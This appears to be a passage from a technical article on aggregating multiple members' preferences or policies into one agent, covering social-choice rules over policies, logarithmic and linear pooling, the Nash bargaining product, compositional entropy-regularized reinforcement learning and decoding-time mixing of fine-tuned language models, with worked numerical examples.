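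- Approval voting picks the policy that the most members approve. A member approves a policy if its F reaches a threshold such as 0.9. At a threshold of 1, this is plurality voting.
- The Borda rule picks the policy with the largest sum of the members' F values.
- The proportional veto core gives any share of the members a veto over the same share of the policies. For example, 60% of the members can block a policy if they all prefer slightly more than 40% of the volume to it. To find an unblocked policy, each of the n members in turn cuts off about 1/n of the volume, removing the remaining policies it likes least.
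- Quantile fairness makes the smallest F as large as possible.

In the three-step example, a policy is three probabilities of going left, so the polytope is a cube. Each member has an F of 2/3 if the agent always goes left and 1/3 if it always goes right. The Borda and quantile rules both choose left every time, but approval voting with a threshold of 0.9 does not, because no member approves of a gain of 3. If the agent breaks ties by the highest total, two members get about 3.8 each and the third gets about 0.7.

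Some policy always gives every member an F of at least 1/e, about 37%. The proof uses the polytope's center of mass. Any flat cut through that point leaves at least 1/e of the volume on each side (Grünbaum's inequality), so every member rates the policy at the center at least as highly as about 37% of the others. But this policy doesn't depend on the members' preferences, so the algorithm for quantile fairness searches for the highest F that a single policy can give every member.

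The winner is harder to compute under some rules than others. Finding the plurality winner is NP-hard because it requires finding the largest group of members whose favorite policies are compatible. NP-hard means that no known algorithm solves every large case efficiently, and here even a good approximation is hard to find. Approval voting is also NP-hard for thresholds above 7/8, but it is easy for thresholds up to 1/e because some policy then satisfies everyone. The difficulty of computing the Borda winner is still unknown.

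Alamdari and colleagues estimated F from 500,000 random policies and used standard optimization software for the rest. With 243 states, 6 actions and 10 members, the sampling took up to two hours and each rule took less than ten minutes. They say that problems with more than thousands of members, states or actions will need better algorithms.

### The warehouse experiments

The rules were tested on an agent that looks after five warehouses, each of which can be normal, at risk or having an incident. At each step the agent either inspects one warehouse, which returns it to normal, or does nothing. Each member cares about certain warehouses, and its penalties for incidents are multiplied by a random factor between 0.25 and the number of members. One version has five members, who each care about a different warehouse, and the other has ten, who each care about a random subset.

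For the results, they rescaled each member's return so that its worst policy scores 0 and its best scores 1. The Gini index measures inequality and is 0 when all members score the same. The geometric mean is high only if no member does very badly. These are averages over ten random instances:

| Rule | Gini, 5 members | Geometric mean, 5 members | Gini, 10 members | Geometric mean, 10 members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
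| Largest sum of returns | 0.44 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.57 |
| Best for the worst-off | 0.29 | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.47 |
| Approval, threshold 0.9 | 0.08 | 0.53 | 0.13 | 0.67 |
| Borda | 0.02 | 0.54 | 0.10 | 0.68 |
| Quantile fairness | 0.02 | 0.54 | 0.06 | 0.65 |

The plain sum did badly because it almost ignored one member. Plurality voting was worse in this respect, because it served one member well and ignored nearly all the others. The experiment shows that volume-based rules can work when reward scales are arbitrary, but it doesn't show that they work better than adding. With ten members, the random factors could make one member's penalties 40 times as large as another's, and the plain sum did not correct for this. A sum of returns rescaled to the range 0 to 1 would also have been unaffected by the factors, but the comparison did not include one.

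### Efficiency without coherence

Voting on whole policies can guarantee that no other policy is better for everyone. Approval voting and quantile fairness may leave several winning policies, so Alamdari and colleagues choose the one with the largest sum of returns. This tie-break makes the result efficient, but the agent still fails three of the checks for coherence.

The Borda rule fails the lottery check because F is not linear in the return. Suppose there is one state with three actions, and each of three members values only one action, different for each member. If a policy takes a member's action with probability p, that member's F is 1 − (1 − p)². A policy that always takes the same action has a Borda score of 1. A policy that chooses among the three with equal probability gives each member an F of 5/9, for a total score of 1.67. The rule therefore strictly prefers a lottery to each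 of its possible outcomes, which no maximizer of expected utility does.

Quantile fairness fails the menu check because the volumes depend on which actions are available. In the same example, it gives each action a probability of 1/3. If the designer adds an exact copy of one action, nothing new becomes possible, but that action and its copy now have a combined probability of about 53%.

It also fails the plan check if the members vote again partway through. After the agent has gone left twice in the three-step example, the remaining policies differ only in the probability of going left at the last step. A new Borda vote would send the agent right, since two members prefer that, and quantile fairness would have it flip a fair coin. The original plan under both rules was to go left. The agent can avoid this if the members vote only once and it then carries out the result.

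*Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (2025) does this for a language model that writes a statement for a group. Its algorithm first finds the probabilities of complete statements that maximize the sum of the logarithms of the members' expected utilities. It then turns them into a policy for writing one token, a word or part of a word, at a time:

π(a|s) = probability of statements that continue from s with a / probability of statements that continue from s

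Suppose statements with a certain opening have a total probability of 30%, and those that continue with a particular token have a total of 12%. The model then writes that token after the opening 40% of the time. It carries out the original decision without making a new one at each token.

### Members that share a goal

Most of these problems shrink or disappear when the members share a reward. The three-step conflict cannot arise, and any cycle must come from errors. Even if three members ranked three actions at random, only 12 of the 216 combinations of rankings, about 6%, would form a cycle, and trained members should agree more often than random ones. Alamdari and colleagues draw the same distinction between their work and an earlier study by Noothigattu and colleagues, which treats the members' rewards as noisy versions of one true reward.

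Even when the members share a goal, their vote can pick the worse action. Suppose three members vote at each of three steps. Going left is worth 6 and going right is worth 1, but at each step only one member has explored enough to discover the 6. The other two value left at 0, and all three value right at 1. The majority votes for right every time, which earns 3 in total. The average of the estimates is 2 for left and 1 for right, so an agent that averages goes left every time and earns 18. If the estimates of 6 were wrong and left were worth 0, averaging would earn nothing and voting would still earn 3.

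## Multiplying policies, logarithmic pooling and the Nash product

Some reinforcement-learning methods train a policy directly, so a committee may have only action probabilities to combine. Averaging them gives the linear pool:

P(a|s) = Σᵢ βᵢπᵢ(a|s)

Multiplying them gives the logarithmic pool:

P(a|s) = (1/Z) Πᵢ πᵢ(a|s)^βᵢ

Here Πᵢ means a product over the members, and the weights βᵢ are positive and add up to 1. Z is the sum of these products over all actions, so dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1.

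Suppose that two members with equal weights share control of a car that is approaching an obstacle:

| | Swerve left | Brake | Swerve right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | 0.69 | 0.30 | 0.01 |
| Member 2 | 0.01 | 0.30 | 0.69 |
| Linear pool | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| Logarithmic pool | 0.18 | 0.64 | 0.18 |

The linear pool usually swerves, because each member has a favorite side. The logarithmic pool usually brakes, because braking is the only action to which both members give more than a tiny probability. A single low probability greatly reduces a product. In an example from *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* (2022), one forecaster gives an event a probability of 0.001 and another gives it 0.5. The logarithmic pool is about 0.03, while the linear pool is about 0.25.

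### The policy closest to all the members

Both pools minimize a total distance to the members' policies, but they measure distance in opposite directions. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(P‖π) = Σ P(a) log(P(a)/π(a)), summing over all actions a

It is zero when the two policies are identical, and it is large when P often takes actions that π almost never takes. Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2025), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, give a short derivation of the logarithmic pool from it. Since the weights add up to 1, the weighted sum of the divergences from P to the members is

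Σᵢ βᵢKL(P‖πᵢ) = Σ P(a) log P(a) − Σ P(a) log Πᵢ πᵢ(a)^βᵢ

Write G for the logarithmic pool, so that the product inside the last logarithm is Z·G(a). The right-hand side then becomes

KL(P‖G) − log Z

Z doesn't depend on P, so the sum is smallest when KL(P‖G) is zero, which happens only when P is the logarithmic pool. For any other policy, the sum exceeds the minimum by KL(P‖G), an identity that *Information from coincidences* (2026) also derives. In the car example, the sum is 0.76 for the logarithmic pool and 1.01 for the linear pool.

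If the divergences are instead KL(πᵢ‖P), the same kind of calculation gives the linear pool. This divergence is large when the combined agent almost never does something that member i often does. A designer therefore has a reason to average if the goal is to preserve what each member often does, and to multiply if the priority is to avoid actions that some member almost never takes.

### Removing and merging actions

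Statisticians developed these pools to combine opinions about facts. *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) credits the logarithmic pool to Peter Hammond, citing a 1986 review by Christian Genest and James Zidek. The pool's main attraction is a property called external Bayesianity. Dietrich and List (2014), in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, explain it as a requirement that, if everyone receives the same new evidence, the group should reach the same probabilities whether the members update before pooling or the group updates afterwards.

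This holds because updating on evidence multiplies each member's probability for x by a likelihood L(x) and then rescales. The product therefore contains L(x) raised to each member's weight, and since the weights add up to 1, these factors multiply to L(x).

For a committee of agents, the most useful kind of "evidence" is that some actions are unavailable, which gives those actions a likelihood of 0 and every other action a likelihood of 1. *Composite Bayesian inference* (2015) notes that eliminating options this way does not bias the pool toward any of the remaining ones. Suppose a truck blocks the right side of the road, and each member rescales its probabilities for the other two actions so that they sum to 1. The logarithmic pool still favors braking over swerving left by 3.6 to 1. The linear pool favored swerving left by 0.35 to 0.30 before, but now favors braking by 0.64 to 0.36. If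 the agent always takes its most probable action, the linear pool can therefore fail the menu check, while the logarithmic pool passes it.

The linear pool has the advantage that merging actions doesn't change their total probability. Each member gives the two swerves a total probability of 0.70. If the designer treats the swerves as one action, both pools swerve 70% of the time. If they are separate actions, the linear pool still swerves 70% of the time, but the logarithmic pool swerves only 36%, less often than either member. Dietrich and List report a theorem that with more than two possible outcomes, only linear pools keep unanimous opinions unchanged and base the probability of each event solely on the members' probabilities for that event.

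External Bayesianity singles out the logarithmic pool only under extra conditions. *Composite Bayesian inference* reports a proof that it does so if, apart from rescaling, the pooled probability of each outcome depends only on the members' probabilities for that outcome. Dietrich and List point out that without such a condition, the weights may also vary with the members' opinions in certain ways. They find the extra conditions technical and not compelling on their own. *Information from coincidences* therefore overstates this when it calls the logarithmic pool the only rule with this property.

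### Vetoes and independent evidence

A member that gives an action zero probability vetoes it, because the product is then zero whatever probabilities the others give. If every action is vetoed by at least one member, Z is zero and the pool does not exist, which is why Dietrich and List allow only positive probabilities. Softmax policies satisfy this condition, but a tiny probability can act almost like a veto. Suppose four members take the first of two actions with probability 0.9, and a fifth takes it with probability one in a million. With equal weights, the logarithmic pool takes the first action only 27% of the time, compared with 72% for the linear pool. This may be the right outcome if the fifth member's reward includes a catastrophe that the others' rewards leave out, but if all five share a reward, one overconfident network has outweighed four better ones.

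Members with a shared reward also raise a question about the exponents. Suppose that three members each give an action a probability of 0.9 of being the better of two. The logarithmic pool gives 0.9 as well. But if each member reached this figure from separate evidence, starting from even odds, the evidence together supports a higher probability. Multiplying without weights gives

0.9³ / (0.9³ + 0.1³) = 0.9986

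Dietrich and List recommend this multiplicative pooling when each member's information is private, and geometric averaging, also called logarithmic pooling, when all members have the same information. Ensembles usually fall between these cases. If three networks learned from the same recordings, an unweighted product counts that evidence three times.

### Multiplied probabilities are added Q-values

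For softmax policies, multiplying probabilities is the same as adding Q-values. A member's probability for an action is proportional to exp(Qᵢ(s,a)/T), and multiplying exponentials adds their exponents:

Πᵢ πᵢ(a|s)^βᵢ ∝ exp(Σᵢ βᵢQᵢ(s,a)/T)

The symbol ∝ means "proportional to". The logarithmic pool is therefore the softmax policy for the weighted average of the Q-values. With equal weights and a temperature of 1, the five members from the earlier table produce these pools:

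| | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average Q-value | 4 | 4.4 | 8.8 | 5.2 |
| Logarithmic pool | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.95 | 0.03 |
| Linear pool | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.25 |

The logarithmic pool favors c, the utilitarian choice, although the other four members each give c a probability of about 1% or less, and one of them gives it almost none. Member 4 values c at 40 and gives every other action a probability below one in a quadrillion. This nearly vetoes those actions, and it counts against them much more strongly than the other members' low probabilities for c count against c. The linear pool behaves more like a plurality vote, because at this temperature most members put nearly all their probability on their favorite.

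Multiplying policies therefore has the same scale problem as adding Q-values. If members have different temperatures, member i's effective weight is βᵢ/Tᵢ, so halving a member's temperature doubles that weight. Boltzmann multiplication, which did well in Wiering and van Hasselt's mazes, is the unweighted product of the members' policies. For n policies at temperature T, this product equals their equally weighted logarithmic pool at temperature T/n.

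The pool is also as coherent as a single softmax agent, because minimizing the sum of KL divergences is the same as maximizing the expected weighted average of the Q-values, divided by T, plus a bonus for randomness.

The word "product" can suggest a different rule, the Nash product, which multiplies the members' utilities. The two rules coincide only if a member's utility for an action is its probability of taking that action. If the Q-values are the utilities, the Nash product multiplies the Q-values themselves. With a disagreement value of 0 for every member, the products are

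- a: 10 × 10 × 0 × 0 × 0 = 0
- b: 5 × 5 × 5 × 5 × 2 = 1,250
- c: 1 × 1 × 1 × 40 × 1 = 40
- d: 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 × 10 = 2,560

So multiplying the policies favors c, and multiplying the Q-values favors d. After taking logarithms, the first rule adds up Q and the second, the Nash product, adds up log Q, so raising one member's value from 1 to 2 counts as much in the Nash product as raising another's from 20 to 40.

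### Nash's bargaining solution

In 1950 the mathematician John Nash asked which agreement two bargainers should reach if each can fall back on a known outcome, the disagreement point. He allowed them to agree on lotteries and set four conditions:

1. Efficiency: no available agreement is better for one bargainer and at least as good for the other.
2. Symmetry: if the problem looks the same from both sides, both gain equally.
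3. Scale invariance: changing the unit or zero point of a bargainer's utility does not change the agreement.
4. Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the rule passes the menu check as long as the disagreement point stays the same.

Only one rule meets all four, and it extends to any number of members. Among the outcomes that give each member at least its disagreement value dᵢ, it maximizes the product of the gains:

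Πᵢ (uᵢ − dᵢ)

To see why for two members, take the outcome with the largest product and rescale each member's utility so that disagreement is worth 0 and this outcome is worth 1. No available outcome (x, y) can have x + y above 2, because mixing a small chance of it with (1, 1) would raise the product above 1, which is the maximum. Now suppose every outcome with x + y up to 2 were available. By efficiency and symmetry, the agreement would be (1, 1). By independence, it is still (1, 1) when only the real options remain, and by scale invariance, the same outcome is the agreement in the original units.

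The rule is scale invariant, so d would still win in the five-member table if member 4's Q-values were ten times as large. The rule also passes the unanimity check because it is efficient.

The disagreement point matters as much to the Nash product as units do to a sum. Suppose the fallback is worth 3 to each of members 1 to 4 and 0 to member 5. The gains from b are then 2 for everyone, with a product of 32. The gains from d are 1, 1, 1, 1 and 10, with a product of 10. The winner changes from d to b, and a and c are excluded because they leave some members worse off than the fallback.

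Such actions must be excluded because two losses multiply to a positive number. If the fallback were worth −1 to member 5, a would have a product of 441 against 48 for b, even though members 3 and 4 would each lose 3 under a. The online essay *unpacking geometric rationality* discusses this problem and notes that the fallback becomes ambiguous with more than two members, since some might cooperate without the rest. Members inside one agent cannot walk away, so a designer has to decide whether disagreement means standing still, acting at random or something else. This choice affects how much each member gets.

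The Nash product makes little sense for members that share a reward, because one member's mistaken 0 would eliminate an action, however highly the others rated it.

### Geometric rationality

Like the Borda rule over whole policies, the Nash product can rank a lottery above every single action, so it fails the coherence test. In the five-member table, with a disagreement value of 0, the lottery with the highest product chooses d about 74% of the time, c 17% and a 9%. The members' expected values are then 4, 4, 3.1, 9.9 and 7.6, and their product is about 3,760, compared with 2,560 for d alone.

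The mathematician Scott Garrabrant defends such choices in a series of essays on what he calls geometric rationality. It takes a geometric average over the members and an ordinary average over what might happen:

Πᵢ (E[uᵢ])^wᵢ, where the weights wᵢ add up to 1

Garrabrant (2022), in *Utilitarianism Meets Egalitarianism*, interprets wᵢ as the probability of turning out to be person i when choosing without knowing who one is. He also shows that we can always rescale the utilities so that the Nash solution has both the largest sum and the best result for the worst-off person. In the table, for example, if we divide each member's row by that member's expected value from the best lottery, that lottery is worth exactly 1 to everyone. The rescaled totals are 5 for a, c and d and 4.87 for b, so no lottery can total more than 5, and none can give every member more than 1.

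The Nash solution maximizes a weighted sum whose weights depend on the available options. Before any rescaling, it is a compromise between maximizing the sum and helping the worst-off. Rachmilevitch (2014), in *The Nash solution is more utilitarian than egalitarian*, proves formal versions of the claim that this compromise puts more emphasis on the sum.

Garrabrant knowingly gives up the independence axiom. *unpacking geometric rationality* retells his example of a married couple, Alice and Bob, who are choosing where to live. Here are some illustrative values with a disagreement value of 0:

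| | Atlanta | Boston | San Francisco |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Bob | 1 | 3 | 10 |
| Product | 3 | 6 | 20 |

Between Atlanta and Boston, the couple chooses Boston. Now suppose there is an 80% chance that Bob gets a job in San Francisco and they move there. If Atlanta is their backup, Alice expects 2.2 and Bob 8.2, for a product of 18.0. If Boston is their backup, they expect 2.0 and 8.6, for a product of 17.2. They now choose Atlanta as the backup because Bob already expects to do very well and Alice does not, so the Nash product fails the lottery check.

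It also threatens the plan check. If the job falls through, a fresh calculation favors Boston, and the couple would pay to change a plan they had just made. Garrabrant answers that they should keep to the plan, because Bob accepted Atlanta in return for his chance of San Francisco. A trained agent could do this only if it kept a record of the lotteries it had already faced. A policy based only on the current state would treat a couple that has lost its chance of San Francisco the same as one that never had it.

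Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, but this does not represent the agent as an expected-utility maximizer, although *unpacking geometric rationality* suggests that it could. The logarithm applies to each member's expected utility, whereas an expected-utility maximizer would need to average the logarithms of the outcomes. Averaging the logarithms passes the lottery check but fails the unanimity check. Suppose one option gives two members 4 each, and another is a coin flip between (9, 1) and (1, 9). Both members prefer the coin flip, which is worth 5 to each. The average logarithm of the product is log 16 for the sure option and log 9 for the coin flip, so this rule picks the sure option. The Nash product picks the coin flip, by 25 to 16. Harsanyi's theorem implies that any rule other than a weighted sum must fail at least one of these checks.

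Some critics conclude that the Nash product is a fair decision procedure and that the couple has no preferences of its own. Others object to the list of options. *The Geometric Importance of Side Payments* argues that Nash's solution can be inefficient if the model leaves out compensation. Suppose that Alice and Bob divide 100 tokens, each worth 1 dollar to Alice and 10 to Bob. Maximizing the Nash product gives each 50 tokens, worth 50 dollars to Alice and 500 to Bob. If Bob instead takes all the tokens and pays Alice 100 dollars, she gains 100 dollars and he gains 900. Trained agents have no money, but a committee can compensate a member in later decisions, which is one reason to bargain over whole policies.

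### When every member gains from pooling

Lee and colleagues apply the logarithmic pool to agents that consist only of a probability distribution over outcomes. They take the logarithm of an outcome's probability as the agent's utility for it, because language-model training maximizes the log-probability of text. A softmax agent fits this description, since its log-probabilities equal its Q-values divided by T, apart from a constant in each state. Member i gains from joining a pool P if it expects more utility from P than from its own distribution:

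Δᵢ = Σ P(x) log πᵢ(x) − Σ πᵢ(x) log πᵢ(x) > 0, summing over all outcomes x

With two possible outcomes, members that disagree can never all gain from pooling. The logarithmic pool lies between two members' probabilities, so if both favor the same outcome, the more confident member loses because the pool makes that outcome less likely. For example, if two members give an outcome probabilities of 0.6 and 0.9, the pool gives it 0.79, so the first member does better than under its own distribution and the second does worse. If the members favor opposite outcomes, both lose because the pool makes each member's favored outcome less likely than that member's own distribution does.

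With three or more outcomes, every member can gain. Lee and colleagues prove this with members that agree on a favorite and differ on unlikely alternatives, as in this example:

| | Shared favorite | x | y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | 0.89 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Member 2 | 0.89 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| Logarithmic pool | 0.934 | 0.033 | 0.033 |
| Linear pool | 0.89 | 0.055 | 0.055 |

Each member gains 0.04 from the logarithmic pool and loses 0.10 from the linear one. Members with different distributions can never all gain from a linear pool, whatever the number of outcomes. Averaging distributions makes the result more random than the members are on average, and by this measure extra randomness is a loss. But the members of some groups cannot all gain from a logarithmic pool either, whatever their weights. In the car example, where the logarithmic pool gave an apparently sensible compromise, both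 members lose about 1.0.

A member could gain more by acting alone and always choosing its own favorite outcome. In the last table, this would raise either member's expected utility by 0.26, over six times the gain from pooling, so the gains from pooling don't show that cooperation is better than acting alone. No pool can improve on always getting the favorite outcome, so the members gain from pooling only because each started out choosing partly at random.

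Lee and colleagues also prove that, for any weights, every distribution with no zero probabilities is the logarithmic pool of some set of distinct members. With two members, for example, we can choose almost any distribution for the second and solve for the first. Describing an agent as a committee is therefore as uninformative as finding a reward for which it is optimal, unless something else identifies the members. An agent that is itself a pool may also benefit from joining a larger pool while one of its own members loses.

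Lee and colleagues use the theory to study the "Waluigi effect", in which training a language model to have a good trait can make the opposite trait easier to bring out. In their model, extra weight on a helpful persona changes the pool. If training keeps the pool close to the original, something must cancel that change, and an opposing persona may gain weight to do so. However, the simplest case of their theorem assumes that there is one opposing persona and that no other persona loses weight. Since the weights add up to 1, the opposing persona would then have to lose weight rather than gain it. The effect therefore needs at least one more persona that can lose weight. They present the analysis as a theoretical baseline and do not claim to have identified such personas in any actual model.

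## Products of policies over many steps and in language models

For a single decision, multiplying softmax policies is the same as averaging Q-values. But over many decisions, multiplying policies that are each best for their own reward usually does not give the best policy for the average reward.

### Soft Q-values

Softmax policies are optimal in entropy-regularized reinforcement learning, where an agent earns a bonus for acting unpredictably. In each state it receives its ordinary reward plus T times the entropy of its policy:

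H(s) = −Σ π(a|s) log π(a|s), summing over all actions a

A soft Q-value counts these future bonuses along with the future rewards. For an optimal agent,

Q(s,a) = E[R(s,a) + γV(s′)], with V(s) = T log Σ exp(Q(s,a)/T)

V(s) is called a soft maximum because it lies slightly above the largest Q-value in the state and approaches it as T shrinks. The optimal policy is then

π(a|s) = exp((Q(s,a) − V(s))/T)

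Haarnoja, Pong and colleagues (2018), in *Composable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, studied what happens when an engineer averages the soft Q-values of members trained on different rewards. The last formula shows why the average is too high. It implies that Qᵢ = Vᵢ + T log πᵢ, so the soft maximum of the averaged Q-values is

T log Σ exp(Σᵢ wᵢQᵢ(s,a)/T) = Σᵢ wᵢVᵢ(s) + T log Z(s)

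Here Z(s) = Σ Πᵢ πᵢ(a|s)^wᵢ normalizes the logarithmic pool. It is 1 if the members have the same policy in s. Otherwise it is smaller, so its logarithm is negative. Each member's Q-values are computed as if the agent will achieve Vᵢ(s) from s, but the pooled policy falls short of the average Vᵢ(s) by at least −T log Z(s). For the two drivers who disagreed about which way to swerve, Z is 0.47 and the shortfall is 0.76T.

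Suppose that an agent first goes left or right. Going right ends the episode and pays both members 0.75. Going left leads to a fork, where one exit pays 1 to member 1 and the other pays 1 to member 2. With T = 0.1 and no discounting, the values at the start are:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the members' soft Q-values | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| True soft Q-value for the average reward | 0.57 | 0.75 |
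| Probability under the product policy | 92% | 8% |
| Probability under the optimal policy | 14% | 86% |

Each member values the fork as if it will choose the exit itself. The same mistake kept an earlier agent waiting forever. Either exit is worth 0.5 on average, and the bonus for choosing between them at random adds only 0.07.

### A bound on the error

For two members with equal weights and T = 1, Haarnoja and colleagues proved that the true soft Q-value Q* for the average reward lies within a known distance of the average Q̄:

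Q̄(s,a) ≥ Q*(s,a) ≥ Q̄(s,a) − C(s,a)

C(s,a) = γE[D(s′) + max C(s′,a′)], with the maximum over all actions a′

D(s) is the Rényi divergence of order ½, −2 log Σ √(π₁(a|s)π₂(a|s)). It is zero for identical policies and infinite for policies that share no actions. C is the discounted sum of these divergences along the path where the members disagree most.

A second bound limits how much the agent loses by following the product policy:

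L(s,a) = γE[C(s′,a′) + L(s′,a′)], with a′ drawn from the product policy

Haarnoja and colleagues say this bound is probably quite loose, and a simple case shows how loose it can be. Suppose the two drivers face the same obstacle at every step, whatever they do, and the discount factor is 0.9. Then D is 1.53 everywhere, C is 13.7, and the bound allows a loss of up to 124. The actual loss is zero, because the averaged Q-values are too high by the same amount for every action and the product policy is therefore still optimal. Overestimation changes the agent's choices only when some actions lead to more disagreement than others.

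The bound suggests that members with more random policies combine better, because their policies overlap more. In a simulated test, a robot arm pushed a cylinder toward a target. One member learned to reach a given x position and the other a given y position. Because of the entropy bonus, each member spread its choices over the coordinate that didn't affect its reward, so the other member could control that coordinate. For three targets, the combined policies left the cylinder 0.11, 0.09 and 0.15 from the goal on average. Policies trained directly on the combined goals left it 0.11, 0.12 and 0.18 away, although the variation was as large as most of these differences. Averaging also worked reasonably well for DDPG, although its policies are deterministic and the theory gives no guarantee for them.

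Haarnoja and colleagues then combined two policies on a real robot arm. One had learned to stack Lego blocks and the other to avoid an obstacle. With the obstacle in place, the stacking policy succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts, the avoidance policy in none, and the combined policy in all 10. These goals are easy to reconcile, since the arm can go around the obstacle and still reach the blocks. The result therefore provides little evidence about combining policies whose goals cannot both be met.

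### Correcting the average

Hunt, Barreto and colleagues (2018), in *Composing Entropic Policies using Divergence Correction*, call the plain average "compositional optimism" and derive the exact correction for it:

Q*(s,a) = Σᵢ wᵢQᵢ(s,a) − C(s,a)

C(s,a) = −γT E[log Σ Πᵢ πᵢ(a′|s′)^wᵢ exp(−C(s′,a′)/T)], summing over all actions a′

This C is an exact value, whereas the earlier C was a bound. The proof of the formula starts from the averaged Q-values and repeatedly applies the update for the averaged reward. Each update keeps the average and changes only the correction, which converges to C. In the fork example, C is 0.43 for going left and 0 for going right.

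Their experiments compared the plain average, the corrected average and generalized policy improvement. Generalized policy improvement evaluates every member's policy on the combined reward, then values each action as if the agent would follow the best of those policies afterwards. It tends to underestimate an action's value because it ignores later sequences of actions that no single member would choose.

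On an 8 × 8 grid, the plain average worked well when one member's policy went left and the other's went up, since a diagonal move served both. It did badly when one went left and the other right, because the agent didn't commit to either direction. Generalized policy improvement did badly in the first case and well in the second. Both methods failed on a "tricky" task with the same payoffs as the fork example, where the best policy resembles neither member's. The corrected average did well in all three cases. It also reached the shared reward in tricky versions of the task with a moving point, a jointed arm, a jumping ball and a four-legged robot, while the plain average generally did not.

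However, the correction has to be learned, so the members can no longer be combined as soon as they finish training. It also depends on the weights and becomes harder to estimate as the number of members grows. For two members, Hunt and colleagues tried a shortcut. They learned the correction C only for equal weights, then multiplied it by 4b(1 − b) for weights b and 1 − b. This worked almost as well except in the point-mass task. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) extends the idea to other ways of combining rewards, again with a correction that solves its own recursive equation.

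### Problems in which composition is exact

Some control problems need no correction, but their solution is not a product. In *Compositionality of optimal control laws* (2009), Emanuel Todorov considered problems that share the same dynamics and running costs and differ only in the cost of the final state. The controller can choose any probabilities for the next state, but pays the KL divergence between them and what would happen without control. If vₖ(s) is the lowest expected cost from state s in problem k, then zₖ(s) = exp(−vₖ(s)) satisfies a linear equation. Weighted sums of solutions are therefore solutions too:

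z(s) = Σ wₖzₖ(s), for the final cost f = −log Σ wₖ exp(−fₖ)

The optimal controller for this final cost is a linear pool of the members' controllers, with weights proportional to wₖzₖ(s). The weights depend on the state, and a member's weight rises as its remaining cost falls. In a simulated reaching task, the combined controller moved the hand to one of two targets and could switch targets if something pushed the hand off course.

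The combined final cost is low if any member's cost is low, so the agent in effect solves one task or the other. Haarnoja and colleagues wanted agents that do both. *Will it Blend?* (2018) proves a similar result for entropy-regularized reinforcement learning, where composition is exact for the union of tasks but earlier work had only approximated their intersection. *Leveraging Prior Knowledge in Reinforcement Learning via Double-Sided Bounds* (2023) also requires the tasks' rewards to be identical outside the final states. That condition excludes most committees, because their members assign different rewards before the final states. For such cases, *Bounding the Optimal Value Function in Compositional Reinforcement Learning* (2023) derives upper and lower limits on the combined value from the members' solutions.

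### Mixing whole responses

A language model is also a policy. Its state is the text so far, its action is the next token, and its environment simply appends that token. Developers usually fine-tune such a model by rewarding complete responses and penalizing it for moving away from a reference model, the version they started with. For a response y to a given prompt, the training objective is

E[r(y)] − β KL(π‖π_ref)

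The constant β sets the strength of the penalty. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models*, restate the known solution:

π(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Now take several ideal models that share a reference model and a β but have different rewards, and multiply their probabilities for whole responses, with weights that add up to 1:

Πᵢ πᵢ(y)^wᵢ ∝ π_ref(y)^(Σᵢ wᵢ) exp(Σᵢ wᵢrᵢ(y)/β) = π_ref(y) exp(Σᵢ wᵢrᵢ(y)/β)

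The right-hand side is the ideal model for the weighted average of the rewards, so the product is exactly what retraining on that average would ideally produce. It is also as coherent as any one member. The scale problem remains, because a member trained with a smaller β has more influence, just as one with a lower temperature does.

To sample from this mixture directly, a computer would have to add up the products for every possible response, which is infeasible. Engineers therefore usually multiply the members' probabilities for the next token, normalize, pick a token and repeat. This gives a whole response the probability

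Πᵢ πᵢ(y)^wᵢ / (Z₁ × Z₂ × … )

where Zₜ is the normalizer at step t. If the denominator were the same for every response, the two methods would agree. But each Zₜ depends on the text so far and is small where the members disagree. Dividing by it favors responses that pass through disagreement.

Suppose that two models recommend dinner. Both begin with "Grilled" 80% of the time and with "Vegetable" 20% of the time. After "Grilled", model 1 continues with "steak" 99% of the time and "tofu" 1%, and model 2 does the reverse. After "Vegetable", both continue with "curry". With equal weights, the results are:

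| | Grilled steak | Grilled tofu | Vegetable curry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.792 | 0.008 | 0.200 |
| Model 2 | 0.008 | 0.792 | 0.200 |
| Whole-response mixture | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.56 |
| Token-by-token mixture | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 |

The token-by-token mixture usually opens with "Grilled" because both models give that word a high probability, although as the start of different responses. It also fails the unanimity check. If a member's utility is the logarithm of its probability for a response, as Lee and colleagues assumed, each model's expected utility is −2.02 under the whole-response mixture and −2.35 under the token-by-token one, so both models do better under the whole-response mixture.

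An exact next-token rule would multiply each token's score by how well the members' continuations agree after it. In this example, that factor is 0.2 after "Grilled" and 1 after "Vegetable". This factor is Hunt and colleagues' correction without discounting, and computing it for a real model requires summing over every possible continuation.

### Experiments with fine-tuned models

Shi, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives*, tested token-by-token mixing as a way to serve users with different priorities without retraining. At each step, their method picks the token with the highest weighted product. They acknowledge that choosing one token at a time may hurt performance. They also bound the loss from imperfectly trained members, but only for the whole-response mixture.

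With three members trained for helpfulness, harmlessness and humor, equal weights earned 12.8% more reward than averaging the networks' parameters. Retraining on the combined rewards still gave a better balance between harmlessness and humor, at a higher cost. In another test, they combined a 7-billion-parameter coding model with two 13-billion-parameter models, one trained for safety and one for general answer quality:

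| | Reasoning | Math | Toxicity (lower is better) | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding model | 49.1 | 33 | 5 | 41.7 |
| Safety model | 48.3 | 45.5 | 0 | 26.2 |
| Quality model | 49.4 | 49.5 | 1.1 | 27.4 |
| Equal weights | 55.7 | 48.5 | 0.01 | 22.0 |
| 75% coding, 10% safety, 15% quality | 53.0 | 44 | 0.58 | 45.1 |

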